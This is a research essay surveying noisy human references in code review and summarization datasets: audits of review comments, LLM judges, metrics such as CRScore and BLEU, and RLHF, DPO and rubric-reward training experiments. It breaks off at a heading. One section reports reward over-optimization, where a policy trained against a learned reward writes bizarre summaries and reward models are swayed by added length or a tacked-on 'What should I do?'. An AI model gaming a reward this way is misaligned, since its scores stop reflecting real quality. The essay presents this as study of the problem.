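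Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 270 comments from CodeReviewer's training set. They called a comment valid if it clearly requested a change that would improve the code, and noisy otherwise. They labeled 98 comments (36%) noisy, including "Why do we have this flag?" Two researchers labeled the first 50 independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their labels, kappa rose to 0.83. One of them then labeled the other 220, consulting colleagues on ambiguous cases, so the estimate depends partly on how that person applied the definition.

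In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) added a further requirement. Two reviewers independently read 383 random pairs from CodeReviewer and decided whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to write after seeing only the diff hunk. Their initial agreement was fairly high (kappa = 0.76). After resolving their disagreements, they judged 184 pairs (48%) unsuitable for training and sorted them into three categories.

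| Category | Pairs | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of actionability | 98 | 56 requests for clarification, 32 remarks that called for no action |
| Dependence on missing context | 61 | 44 comments impossible to infer from the hunk, 14 about other lines in the file |
| Ambiguity | 25 | 20 unclear comments, 5 from reviewers unsure whether there was a problem |

Their paper also cites noise rates of 38% from Tufano and colleagues and 25% from Liu and colleagues, but the original papers report 25% and 36%, respectively.

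In CodeReviewer alone, 32% of human comments failed when researchers discarded mainly those that were incomprehensible or requested no change, and 36% failed when they required a clear request for improvement. The failure rate rose to 48% when the comment also had to follow from the diff hunk, and to 92% under Lu and colleagues' four tests. The samples differed, but much of the variation probably comes from the researchers' criteria. The failure rate exceeded half only under the strictest of these criteria.

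### Grading every comment with a model

In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to grade 176,613 review comments from the CodeReviewer dataset. The model scored each comment from 1 to 10 for relevance, clarity and conciseness. It classed 62.6% as prescriptive, meaning that they recommended a specific action, and 1.23% as uncivil. The same model then rewrote the comments to create a new dataset, CuREV.

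The comments' average clarity is uncertain because the researchers' two papers disagree. The text of the 2025 paper puts it at 4.89, while Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, put it at 6.89. The tables in both papers list 6.89 for clarity and 7.71 for conciseness, but these two figures appear to be in the wrong columns. The tables also give separate averages for civil and uncivil comments. Weighting those by the share of each kind gives an overall clarity of

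$$0.9877 \times 7.75 + 0.0123 \times 4.34 \approx 7.71.$$

The same calculation gives 6.90 for conciseness, which matches the other figure apart from rounding. The average clarity score was therefore probably 7.71, so the judge rated the comments much clearer than the 2025 text suggests.

A set of comments with a good average score can still include many weak ones. The researchers removed 5,895 comments that scored below 4 for relevance, such as "This is gross". In the 2026 paper, they classed 77,824 of the remaining 170,718, or 46%, as low quality because they were uncivil or scored below 7 for clarity or conciseness. The average conciseness score was just under 7, so a slightly more lenient judge might have passed many more comments.

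Before scoring each human comment, the judge wrote the comment it considered perfect for the change, and its instructions allowed it to use that comment as a reference. The researchers added this step because the judge had tended to give scores of 9 or 10 on every criterion. The step made the scores more varied, but it could penalize a reviewer who noticed a different problem than the judge did. For instance, if the judge's ideal comment were about a badly named variable, it might give a low relevance score to a correct comment about repeated database queries.

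To check the judge, two of the researchers graded 100 comments themselves. Their agreement with it was high for relevance (kappa 0.85) and lower for conciseness (0.76) and clarity (0.64), though most disagreements were small. Later, two other language models graded a selected set of 1,668 comments. The rank correlations between their scores and the judge's were about 0.6 for relevance and 0.5 for clarity, but only 0.33 and 0.34 for conciseness. Ben Sghaier and colleagues describe the models' agreement as strong, which overstates it for conciseness, one of the criteria used to decide which comments counted as low quality.

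### Comments that worked in conversation

The main objection to these audits is that many of the failing comments served their purpose in the review. Tufano and colleagues give the example "ah, ok, that would be clearer", which makes sense only as an answer to an earlier message. Centellas-Claros and colleagues regard questions and remarks as legitimate parts of a review and object to calling them noise. Many questions, such as "why do we need this?", are useful only if the code's author can reply.

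This reply could apply to a large share of the failures. In Centellas-Claros and colleagues' sample, 159 of the 184 unsuitable comments either called for no action or depended on missing context. The other 25 were ambiguous, though some may have been clear to the people in the thread. But the researchers classified the comments by content and did not check whether they had worked, so a question that the code's author ignored would still count as a request for clarification. Finding out how many questions were useful would require reading the full threads to see which ones led to an explanation or a better change.

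The reply does not excuse comments that colleagues would find inadequate. *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its criteria on earlier research and a survey of 103 people with code review experience, most of them professional developers. The criteria are relevance, informativeness and expression, which covers language and tone. At least 15 respondents said a comment should give reasons or context, so the researchers made this an essential part of informativeness.

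By these standards, 28.8% of sampled comments from open-source projects failed at least one criterion, most often informativeness. One reviewer wrote only "please revert this change". The code's author could ask why, but that would take another exchange, and the survey suggests that developers want the reason at the start. Some sampled comments may have had reasons elsewhere in the thread, but an instruction with no reason anywhere is a weak comment, even between colleagues.

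Insults are also failures, even in conversational comments, and the judge rated 1.23% of comments, about 2,200, as uncivil. Differences in skill probably account for some of the other failures. Lin (2024) points out in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* that reviewers on public projects vary in experience, which may affect the quality of their feedback.

A review comment that depends on code outside the diff hunk can be reasonable but still make a poor training example. The reviewer could open the rest of the file, but a model trained on the hunk cannot, so imitation teaches it to guess what the reviewer saw. Of the 61 comments that depended on missing context, 15 referred to other lines in the same file or to another part of the same commit. A tool could find the code those 15 comments discuss by reading the whole commit and the files it changed. Others depended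 on earlier messages or on knowledge that the hunk did not contain. Centellas-Claros and colleagues recommend giving models more context and letting them request information or decline to comment when they still lack it.

Much of the evidence therefore points to a mismatch between the examples and the task, although some comments were poor by any reasonable standard. The audits cannot separate the two causes because none of them commissioned new comments. Zhang and colleagues did commission new summaries in their study of news summarization. A comparable study would ask experienced reviewers to write one self-contained comment per change, using only the code available to the model. If their comments met the criteria, the instructions and setting would explain much of the failure. If those comments also failed, the criteria might be unrealistic. Each criterion looks achievable on its own,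 since at least 36% of the comments scored 6 or higher on it in the students' grading.

### Grading without human references

These comments are a poor standard for judging automated reviewers. In *CRScore*, Naik, Alenius and colleagues (2024) had two trained raters score CodeReviewer's human references and the output of nine automated systems on 300 code changes, using a scale of 1 to 5.

| Comments | Conciseness | Comprehensiveness | Relevance |
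|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.05 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| Average of nine systems | 2.57 | 1.84 | 1.99 |
| GPT-3.5, the best system | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.90 |

The references barely beat the average system on relevance and lost to GPT-3.5 on all three measures. The design favored broad reviews, though, because raters judged comprehensiveness against a list of claims about each change. A reviewer who reported one serious bug and nothing else could score low.

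BLEU, which scores a comment by the words it shares with a reference comment, had almost no correlation with human ratings of relevance across individual comments. This is partly because most code changes can have several good reviews, while CodeReviewer has only one reference for each. In one example, a human reviewer asked whether a function would slow the program down, and a model questioned an odd condition in the same code. Both points were valid, but the model's comment got a BLEU score of only 0.05.

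CRScore, the metric that Naik and colleagues propose, avoids human references. A language model lists claims about the change and its likely effects, and code analysis tools add possible faults. Another model measures how closely each sentence of a review matches each item on the list. Conciseness, $C$, is the share of sentences that match at least one item, and comprehensiveness, $K$, is the share of items that at least one sentence matches. Relevance combines them:

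$$R = \frac{2CK}{C+K}.$$

If both sentences of a review match the list but cover only two of its four items, then $C = 1$, $K = 0.5$ and $R = 0.67$. A review whose sentences all match the list and together cover all four items would score 1.0, regardless of what a human reviewer had written.

CRScore's relevance score had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings. About 83% of the generated claims were correct, and errors in the rest raised or lowered some reviews' scores. A GPT-4o judge that saw the human references did slightly better, at 0.61. Weak references may therefore still help a judge that compares meaning, although the experiment did not test the same judge without them.

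*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether one AI agent could review code as well as several specialized agents. The study stopped comparing generated comments with human ones because imperfect references could penalize better outputs. Instead, judges rated the agents' comments on 328 Java changes for conciseness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and validity. The first three measures came from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, and validity came from Liu and colleagues. Much of this rubric had already been used to identify weak human comments.

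The researchers reused the judges' original code, and the CuREV judge begins by writing its own ideal comment. Three of the five "reference-free" scores may therefore still depend on a reference written by a model. The other two measures, validity and accuracy, show why a rubric also needs to check whether a comment is true. One single-agent system, using GPT-4o-mini, produced comments that were valid 94.7% of the time, meaning that they explicitly requested changes intended to improve the code. Yet the accuracy judge rated only 55.8% accurate and another 15.4% partly accurate, while the remaining 28.8% failed to identify the real issues. Even if every invalid comment was also inaccurate, at least 23.5% of the system's comments were valid but wrong or irrelevant. Some of the 64% of human comments that Liu and colleagues called valid could likewise have asked for the wrong change.

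## Training experiments in summarization

The audits found many weak references, but an audit can't show how much those references limit a model, or whether a different training signal can help it surpass them. Stiennon and colleagues tested both in their Reddit experiment. People compared the references with summaries from models trained to imitate them, and with summaries from models further trained on human judgments. Later experiments replaced those judgments with explicit criteria, which is closer to a rubric reward, but most also used models instead of people to evaluate the results.

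### The Reddit data and the learned reward

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The researchers kept 123,169 of about three million such posts. They removed duplicates, chose forums that a general reader could follow, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would affect the comparisons less. More than half of the remaining posts came from a single forum about relationships. A reward model later scored the discarded summaries more than half a point lower on average than the kept ones, so the models' summaries were compared with references that were better than the usual TL;DR.

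Hired labelers then made 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries of the same post. Their instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. This list resembles a rubric, but the labelers weighed the qualities themselves and recorded only which summary they preferred and how confident they were. Before reading the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

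In about 28,000 of the comparisons, one of the two summaries was the human reference. Labelers chose the better summary in each pair, whereas self-play fine-tuning would always have counted the reference as the winner. The reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices, and its scores were normalized so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

The researchers started with a policy fine-tuned on the reference summaries, then used reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$. This stage needed no references, so they could use 287,790 posts, including many whose summaries they had discarded.

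The larger of the two main policies, with 6.7 billion parameters, reached a KL divergence of 14 from the starting policy. Since $e^{14}$ is about 1.2 million, a typical summary by the trained policy was over a million times as probable as it had been at the start. Over 48 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.3 per token. The penalty for this divergence was $0.05 \times 14 = 0.7$ points of reward.

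### Below the references, then above them

Labelers compared each model's summaries with the references. A score of 50% would mean that they liked the two equally.

| Model | Share of comparisons won against the references |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |
| The same, adjusted for length | about 65% |

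The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, so the researchers adjusted for length. They fitted a logistic regression that used the source of each summary and the ratio of their lengths to predict which one would be preferred, then calculated the results for summaries of equal length. Length accounted for about a third of the difference between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its imitation-only counterpart, but the feedback model still beat the reference summaries after the adjustment.

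Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger feedback model's summaries, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries by the imitation-only model of the same size. The feedback model also did better than the imitation-only model on coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the largest improvement in coverage.

Models trained only by imitation wrote slightly worse summaries than the references they learned from, even at ten times the size of the smaller model trained with human feedback. Sampling at a temperature of zero did not change this, although a temperature near zero had let some of the chess models surpass the players they imitated. The feedback models started from the same kind of imitation and saw no better references, so it was the learned reward that let them surpass those references.

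In one example, a model's summary scored higher than the human reference. The post is by a young man asking whether the girl he has taken out several times considers them a couple. The imitation-only model repeated the post's title almost word for word and received 2 out of 7 overall. The human reference received 6 overall but only 4 for accuracy, probably because it called the feelings "obviously mutual" when the post describes a kiss that she avoided. The larger feedback model's summary included the dates, his doubts and his question, and scored 7 on every measure.

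The labelers were told to give at most 5 for accuracy to any summary that added something absent from the post. That rule suits a summary for someone who will never see the post. But the young man was describing his own life to people who could read the full post above his summary, and he may have had reasons for his optimism that he left out of it. Some Reddit references, like the BBC's opening sentences, may have lost points because their writers knew more than the text contained.

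The feedback also improved summaries of news articles. When the researchers applied the models to CNN/DailyMail articles without further training, the larger feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 4.41 for the model that had only imitated Reddit summaries. A model fine-tuned on the news references scored 5.40, with summaries about 70% longer. The references themselves scored 5.54.

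### When the reward kept rising

To test how far they could optimize a learned reward, the researchers trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty. With light optimization, labelers increasingly preferred the policies' summaries to the reference summaries. With further optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while the labelers' actual preference fell, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

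The policy wrote in a bizarre style at a KL divergence of 250, compared with 14 for the larger main policy. Its summary of a 28-year-old man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used much the same phrases and usually ended with a plea for help. The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. The reward model had presumably never seen writing like this during its training.

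The final reward models also had smaller faults. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people chose the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model chose it only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix). When the improvement made the summary longer, people and the reward model both chose it about 89% of the time. A policy trained on this reward would therefore learn to favor length more than the labelers did.

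The smaller reward model had also learned that Reddit summaries often end with a question. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of a reference summary raised its score about two thirds of the time. The larger reward model made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

Similarity to the reference summaries predicted labelers' preferences less well than the reward model did, and it stopped predicting them as the summaries improved. The next table gives the share of pairs in which each measure gave the higher score to the summary a labeler preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model.

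| Measure | Pairs by the imitation-only model | Pairs by the feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
| Larger reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Length | 57% | 56% |
| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Probability under the imitation-only model | 54% | 47% |

Even people found the feedback model's summaries harder to tell apart, but the reward model still agreed with a labeler about as often as a second labeler did. ROUGE predicted labelers' choices no better than chance, and worse than picking the longer summary. The last row shows the quantity that imitation increases for the reference summaries. It also gave no useful indication of which of the feedback model's summaries people would prefer.

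ROUGE also performed poorly as a target. The researchers had an imitation-only model write up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score. When they scored the summaries with ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer samples and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model.

### The comparison nobody paid for

Unlike the imitation-only models, the feedback models benefited from tens of thousands of careful human judgments, which took thousands of hours to collect. A fair test of imitation would spend the same hours commissioning reference summaries and fine-tune a model on those. Stiennon and colleagues considered this prohibitively expensive and left it for future work. Their results show that feedback can overcome the limits of scraped references, but a model that imitated excellent summaries might have done as well.

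In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) made a cheaper comparison of this kind, using models instead of human writers and labelers. They took 14,000 documents from seven datasets, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings, and had 13 models summarize them. A larger model then graded the summaries on three criteria. Faithfulness is the share of sentences that the document supports, completeness is the share of key facts that the summary includes, and conciseness is the share of sentences that contain a key fact.

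The researchers used these grades to train two versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, Meta's open model. One imitated the summary with the highest average grade for each document. The other learned from 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text in each pair more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. A third version imitated the datasets' human-written reference summaries.

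| Training of Llama 3 | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 |
| Imitating human references | 0.774 | 0.496 | 0.666 |
| Imitating the best model summaries | 0.894 | 0.551 | 0.572 |
| Preference pairs | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 |

Training on better examples removed the loss of faithfulness that came from imitating the human references, which suggests that the references caused the loss, not imitation in general. Training on preference pairs still gave higher scores on all three criteria than training on the best summaries. That may be because the pairs also showed the model what to avoid, or because there were several times as many pairs as summaries. Expert human writers might produce better examples than any of the 13 models did.

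Imitating the human references did improve conciseness, and by more than any other method in the table. These references would have counted as good examples under a rubric that scored only conciseness.

Much of the difference from the Reddit experiment comes from the starting model. In 2020, fine-tuning taught a general text predictor what a summary looked like. Llama 3 could already summarize, so fine-tuning it on weak references had less benefit and could do more damage. Li, Chang and colleagues found the same with long answers to questions in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025). They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions, using a mixture of reference answers, and had GPT-4 rate the results from 1 to 5. On questions whose references came from Reddit users, the average rating fell from 3.90 to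 2.19. On questions whose references an OpenAI model had written, it fell only from 3.75 to 3.32.

### Rewards built from explicit criteria

Song and colleagues had people grade summaries of 70 documents on the same three criteria, with three annotators per task. In their grades, preference training raised faithfulness from 0.902 to 0.980, completeness from 0.636 to 0.697 and conciseness from 0.784 to 0.959. This check was important because the automatic scores came from the same grading method that had supplied the training feedback. It confirms that the summaries met the criteria better, but the annotators were not asked which summary they would rather read.

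The study did not grade the human references. Its automatic scoring would have favored them on completeness, because the list of key facts came from the references, so any fact a reference left out could not count against it.

Training for one criterion could also lower scores on the others. Training only for conciseness raised that score to 0.892 but lowered completeness to 0.493. Training only for completeness slightly lowered both of the other scores. Choosing pairs by the average of the three scores gave the best overall result.

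In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) scored human reference summaries alongside the outputs of a model trained with something close to a rubric reward. They used SAMSum, a dataset of short, messenger-style chats with summaries that linguists wrote for the dataset. A judge scored each summary on coverage of key information (40% of the score), correct inferences about the speakers' attitudes and motives (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%). The full reward combined this score with three measures of similarity to the reference: ROUGE, BERTScore and closeness in length.

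The similarity measures had 1.8 of the 2.8 units of weight. If each component runs from 0 to 1, an exact copy of the reference would get 64% of the maximum score before the judge's quality score was added. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3 with the similarity measures alone and another with the criteria added. They then scored both versions' summaries, and the references, with two other models, one that predicts human preferences and one that checks whether the chat supports each claim in the summary.

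| Summaries of SAMSum chats | Predicted preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.497 | 0.755 |
| Trained on similarity alone | 0.488 | 0.685 |
| Trained on similarity and criteria | 0.668 | 0.835 |

The model trained only to imitate the references scored just below them, as the imitation-only models had on Reddit. Adding the criteria to training raised its scores above the references' on both measures but lowered its ROUGE-1 by one point. These results are what we would expect if the references limit a model and the criteria remove that limit.

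The evidence that the summaries were better is weaker than it was for Reddit, because no people rated them. The first measure, which Mei and colleagues call human preference, is a model's prediction. The faithfulness scores are also doubtful. GPT-5 scored 0.614 and GPT-4o scored 0.635, which would mean that more than a third of their claims about a short chat had no support. The checker may have rejected reasonable inferences, such as that a speaker was being sarcastic, and if so it would have penalized the linguists' summaries for them too. This is not enough evidence to call the references "noisy ground truth", as the paper does.

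Model evaluators may also be biased against human writing. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 judgments in which language models compared human and model summaries. All but one of the judges chose the model's summary more often the less its wording overlapped with the human one. A policy that moves away from the wording of the human references could therefore win more of these comparisons without writing better summaries.

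Rewarding faithfulness alone has a different drawback. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had each model write two similar summaries of a document, scored them with two automatic measures of factual consistency, and kept the pair only if both measures scored the same summary higher. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. This stage used no reference summaries.

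BART had first been trained to imitate the reference summaries in XSum, many of which contain facts missing from the article. The new training raised its score on AlignScore, a separate measure of factual consistency, from 61.9 to 86.6. On the Reddit dataset, its score rose from 84.9 to 94.2. But ChatGPT judged the earlier, imitation-only version better overall in three of four tests with BART and a second model, GPT-J. The consistent summaries left out details that might have been wrong, and ChatGPT tended to choose the more detailed ones. Ye and colleagues did not ask people which summaries they preferred or score the references for consistency.

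Their results also raise a doubt about training on overall preferences. On Reddit posts, versions of BART and GPT-J trained on human preferences scored 8 to 12 points lower on AlignScore than the imitation-only versions. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, by contrast, labelers rated the models trained on human feedback as more accurate than the imitation-only ones. The two studies used different models and measured accuracy differently, so they do not directly contradict each other.

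These experiments do not show that models generally summarize better than people. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people ranked human-written reference summaries against those of five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The sources were harder than Reddit posts and included very long documents, sets of documents and European legislation in 24 languages. The human references won between 66% and 90% of the comparisons with each model. They led on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence. When the researchers added newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset.

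## Training experiments in code review

Code review has no equivalent of the Reddit experiment, in which the same labelers judged models trained by imitation and models trained on feedback. Researchers have trained automated reviewers on raw, filtered or rewritten human comments, and have also trained them with rewards for leading to the right fix or covering a checklist. Each group chose its own data and test, so scores from different studies are not comparable. The most informative comparisons are within a study, where only one part of the training changes.

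### Imitating the comments

After auditing the human comments, Lu and colleagues graded five tools built on similar comments. Four are neural networks that learned to write comments, and the fifth, CommentFinder, looks up an old comment about similar code. The test code was 1,000 short Java examples from outside the audited datasets, each with at least one significant problem inside one or a few functions. For a sample of these examples, human graders scored the comments from 1 to 10 using the nine criteria from the audit. They also ranked the five tools and a sixth reviewer, which had no training on review comments.

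| Tool | Brevity | Relevance | Identifies the problem | Explains the problem | Actionability | Average rank of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeReviewer | 9.50 | 5.93 | 2.27 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| Tufano | 8.87 | 4.97 | 1.87 | 1.40 | 2.03 | 2.77 |
| CCT5 | 9.83 | 3.30 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.03 |
| CommentFinder | 8.83 | 2.23 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 4.77 |
| AUGER | 9.17 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 5.77 |

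The tools wrote short, readable comments that almost never explained anything. Human raters gave three of them an average of 1.00 for explanation, the lowest possible score. Lu and colleagues do not give the size of the human-rated sample, but every human average is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests only about 30 ratings for each tool. GPT-4 graded all 1,000 examples and was more lenient, with average explanation scores between 2.16 and 3.44.

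In one example, two methods take the same two locks in opposite orders, so each can wait forever for the other. One tool's response was "Why is this needed". Another's was about a "hoosier state lock block", which has nothing to do with the code.

The human comments in the audit averaged 4.70 and 5.23 for explanation, so the tools seem to explain much less than the comments they learned from. Part of the difference may come from the test, which required the tools to find a particular problem in unfamiliar code, whereas human reviewers choose what to comment on. Choosing the most probable comment, like sampling at a low temperature, would also favor common remarks such as "why is this needed".

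The sixth reviewer, LLM-Reviewer, came first in every human ranking. It is GPT-4 prompted with the nine grading criteria and three example comments. In a small trial, five professional developers also gave it more "Good" ratings than the other tools. But GPT-4 is much more capable than the other models, and only LLM-Reviewer was told to meet the grading criteria. The result therefore shows that the older tools were poor, but not how much their training comments contributed. One could test this by fine-tuning a capable model on the human comments and comparing it with the original, using the same prompt for both.

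The rankings of the five older tools do not depend on GPT-4's advantages. CCT5 and AUGER were reported to match human comments more closely than the earlier Tufano model, but the graders ranked both well below it. Closer imitation had not made the comments better by these criteria.

### Filtering the comments

The simplest repair is to remove the weak comments before training. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments in the CodeReviewer dataset into valid and noisy, then trained existing review models on those classified as valid. The resulting models' comments were 12% to 13% more similar to valid human comments than those of models trained on the full dataset. Similarity to human comments is a weak measure of quality, even when the human comments are valid, but the resulting models' comments were also more informative and relevant.

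A filter helps only as far as it recognizes good examples. Centellas-Claros and colleagues tested how well two OpenAI models did this on the 383 pairs they had classified by hand. They used three prompts, including one that described their categories of unsuitable comments. The table gives some of the results when the models saw only the comment.

| Filter | Pairs kept | Suitable share of those kept | Share of all suitable pairs kept |
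|---|---|---|---|
| None | 383 | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, definitions and criteria | 167 | 71% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, definitions, criteria and categories | 101 | 81% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini, definitions only | 45 | 87% | 20% |

The filter in the second row best balanced keeping suitable pairs with rejecting unsuitable ones, but 29% of the pairs it kept were unsuitable, and it discarded two in five of the suitable ones. The strictest filter in the table left a much cleaner set but discarded 80% of the suitable pairs. Describing the categories of unsuitable comments did not consistently improve the results.

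Showing the models the code as well did not help either. With the prompt in the second row, the suitable share fell from 71% to 60%. This is a bad sign, because the code should help a model judge whether a comment depends on missing context. Both models are old and inexpensive, though, so a current one might do better.

Filtering can use information about the reviewer instead of the text of the comment. Lin proposes training methods that use a reviewer's past experience of writing and reviewing code as a signal of comment quality. A faulty rubric could not distort this signal, because it does not depend on any rubric. However, the signal is indirect, since experienced reviewers may also ask bare questions.

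### Rewriting the comments

To make CuREV, Ben Sghaier and colleagues removed the least relevant comments, a small share of the total, and had Llama-3.1-70B rewrite the rest, instructing it to make each one civil, clear and concise without changing its message. For CuREV+, the model rewrote only the 46% that it had graded as low quality. Each rewriting prompt included ten randomly chosen good comments as examples of style.

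That share depended heavily on the pass mark. It would have been 5% with a mark one point lower and 72% with a mark one point higher.

Comments in both CuREV and CuREV+ scored better than the originals. Among civil comments, average clarity rose from 7.75 out of 10 to about 8.95 in both datasets, and average conciseness rose from 6.93 to 8.05 in CuREV and 8.53 in CuREV+. However, Llama-3.1-70B both rewrote and graded the comments, so some of the gain may reflect a bias toward its own style.

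The criteria also missed the fault that matters most in the audits. For example, CuREV+ kept "Why was this change made?" as a high-quality comment. It is civil, clear and concise, but no criterion required it to explain a problem. More than 4,300 comments in CuREV+ begin with "why". CuREV did improve this question by naming the function call that the reviewer was apparently asking about.

Some rewritten comments include recommendations that the reviewer didn't make. One reviewer asked, with some profanity, whether an invalid ID should be −1 or 0. The CuREV version recommends 0 for consistency with standard conventions, and the CuREV+ version suggests a more explicit value or an exception. The judge classed 62.6% of the original comments as recommending a specific action, compared with 90.2% in CuREV and 92.2% in CuREV+. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suggest that such comments might simply be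 clearer, but part of the increase may come from the model answering questions that reviewers had left open.

The researchers ran two tests on 20,000 comments, each in its original and rewritten forms. In the first, they fine-tuned three copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, on 15,000 comments from each version and tested them on the other 5,000. In the second, they gave the same model, without fine-tuning, the code and one version of the comment, and asked it to revise the code. They compared its revision with the developer's using exact matches and CodeBLEU, an overlap metric that also compares program structure.

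| Measure | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU of generated comments | 7.71 | 11.26 | 11.05 |
| CodeBLEU of revised code | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Exact matches with the developer's revision | 408 | 445 | 463 |
| Repetition among comments (self-BLEU) | not reported | 0.247 | 0.143 |

The first row, which the original CuREV paper reports as a 46% improvement, is weaker evidence for rewriting than it looks. The researchers scored each model against comments from its own version of the dataset, so the references changed along with the training data. A model gets a higher BLEU score when its references are easier to predict, whether or not they are better. If someone replaced every comment in the dataset with "Consider improving this code", a model would soon reproduce that sentence every time and get a perfect score.

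About 74% of CuREV's comments begin with "consider", compared with 6% in CuREV+. Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that this repetition may have inflated CuREV's score, but they still treat the increase as a sign of better learning. CuREV+ is less repetitive and scored almost as high, so repeated openings probably don't explain all of CuREV's gain. Model-written text may still be more predictable in other ways. Scoring all three models against the same references would prevent differences between references from affecting the comparison, and asking developers to compare the comments would be better still.

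The code revision test is fairer because the target is always the change that the developer made. But it measures whether the comments are useful, not whether a model trained on them learns to write useful comments. The rewriting model was also given the code, and it is about ten times the size of the model that made the revisions, so it could have improved the results by adding suggestions that weren't in the reviewer's comment as well as by wording the comment more clearly.

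The size of the benefit is uncertain too. CuREV+ changes only 46% of the comments, so its whole CodeBLEU gain of 0.13 must have come from those. If the sample had the same mix as the full dataset, the score on the changed comments would have had to rise by nearly 0.3. Yet exact matches rose by only 55, or about 0.3% of the sample, which suggests a much smaller improvement.

### Rewarding comments that lead to the right fix

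A developer can also train a model on human comments first, then use a different signal. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this with CodeLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model, in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*. Their framework, CoRAL, used the CodeReviewer data, including the revised code that followed each comment. The model first learned to imitate the comments, then was trained by reinforcement learning to increase one of several rewards, with a KL penalty.

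One reward measured how close the generated comment was in meaning to the human one. The other kind measured whether the comment helped a second model revise the code. The second model wrote a revision from the code and the generated comment, and the reward depended on how well that revision matched the developer's. The researchers measured the match by the second model's loss on the developer's revision and by CrystalBLEU, an overlap metric for code.

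| Training | Reward before | Reward after | Median BLEU against human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | | | 7.05 |
| Closeness to the human comment | 0.18 | 0.29 | 7.68 |
| Revision loss (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 7.31 |
| Revision match (CrystalBLEU) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 8.67 |

Unlike in the CuREV test, all models' comments here were scored against the same references, so the BLEU scores are comparable. Surprisingly, rewarding a match with the developer's code brought the comments closer to the human wording than rewarding closeness to the human comment did. One possible reason is that the second model had learned to revise code from human comments. If it follows instructions best when they resemble those in its training data, a reward based on its revisions would indirectly favor human-like wording.

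Ben Sghaier and colleagues chose between the rewards by BLEU, which had almost no correlation with human ratings of relevance in the CRScore study. They judged usefulness only for the model trained with the winning reward, CrystalBLEU, using OpenAI's o3-mini to compare its comments with the imitation-only model's. Across 1,000 pairs, o3-mini chose the CrystalBLEU-trained model's comment in 70%, the imitation-only model's in 25%, and neither in 5%. When people checked 100 pairs, they agreed with o3-mini on 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.62.

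This is reasonable evidence that the revision reward improved on imitation alone, but it does not show that rewarding usefulness works better than rewarding similarity, because o3-mini never compared the two. It would be easy to run the same comparison on the similarity-trained model, with developers as judges.

The revision reward also depends on the human reviewer, because the developer's revision was a response to the reviewer's comment. If the reviewer asked for a clearer variable name and the model instead pointed out a real database bug, the second model would fix the bug. Its code would then match the developer's less well, so the more valuable comment would receive a lower reward. The model doesn't have to match the reviewer's wording, but it is still rewarded for raising the same problem. Running the revised code would be a direct test, and would reward any comment that led to a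 real improvement.

### Rewarding a checklist

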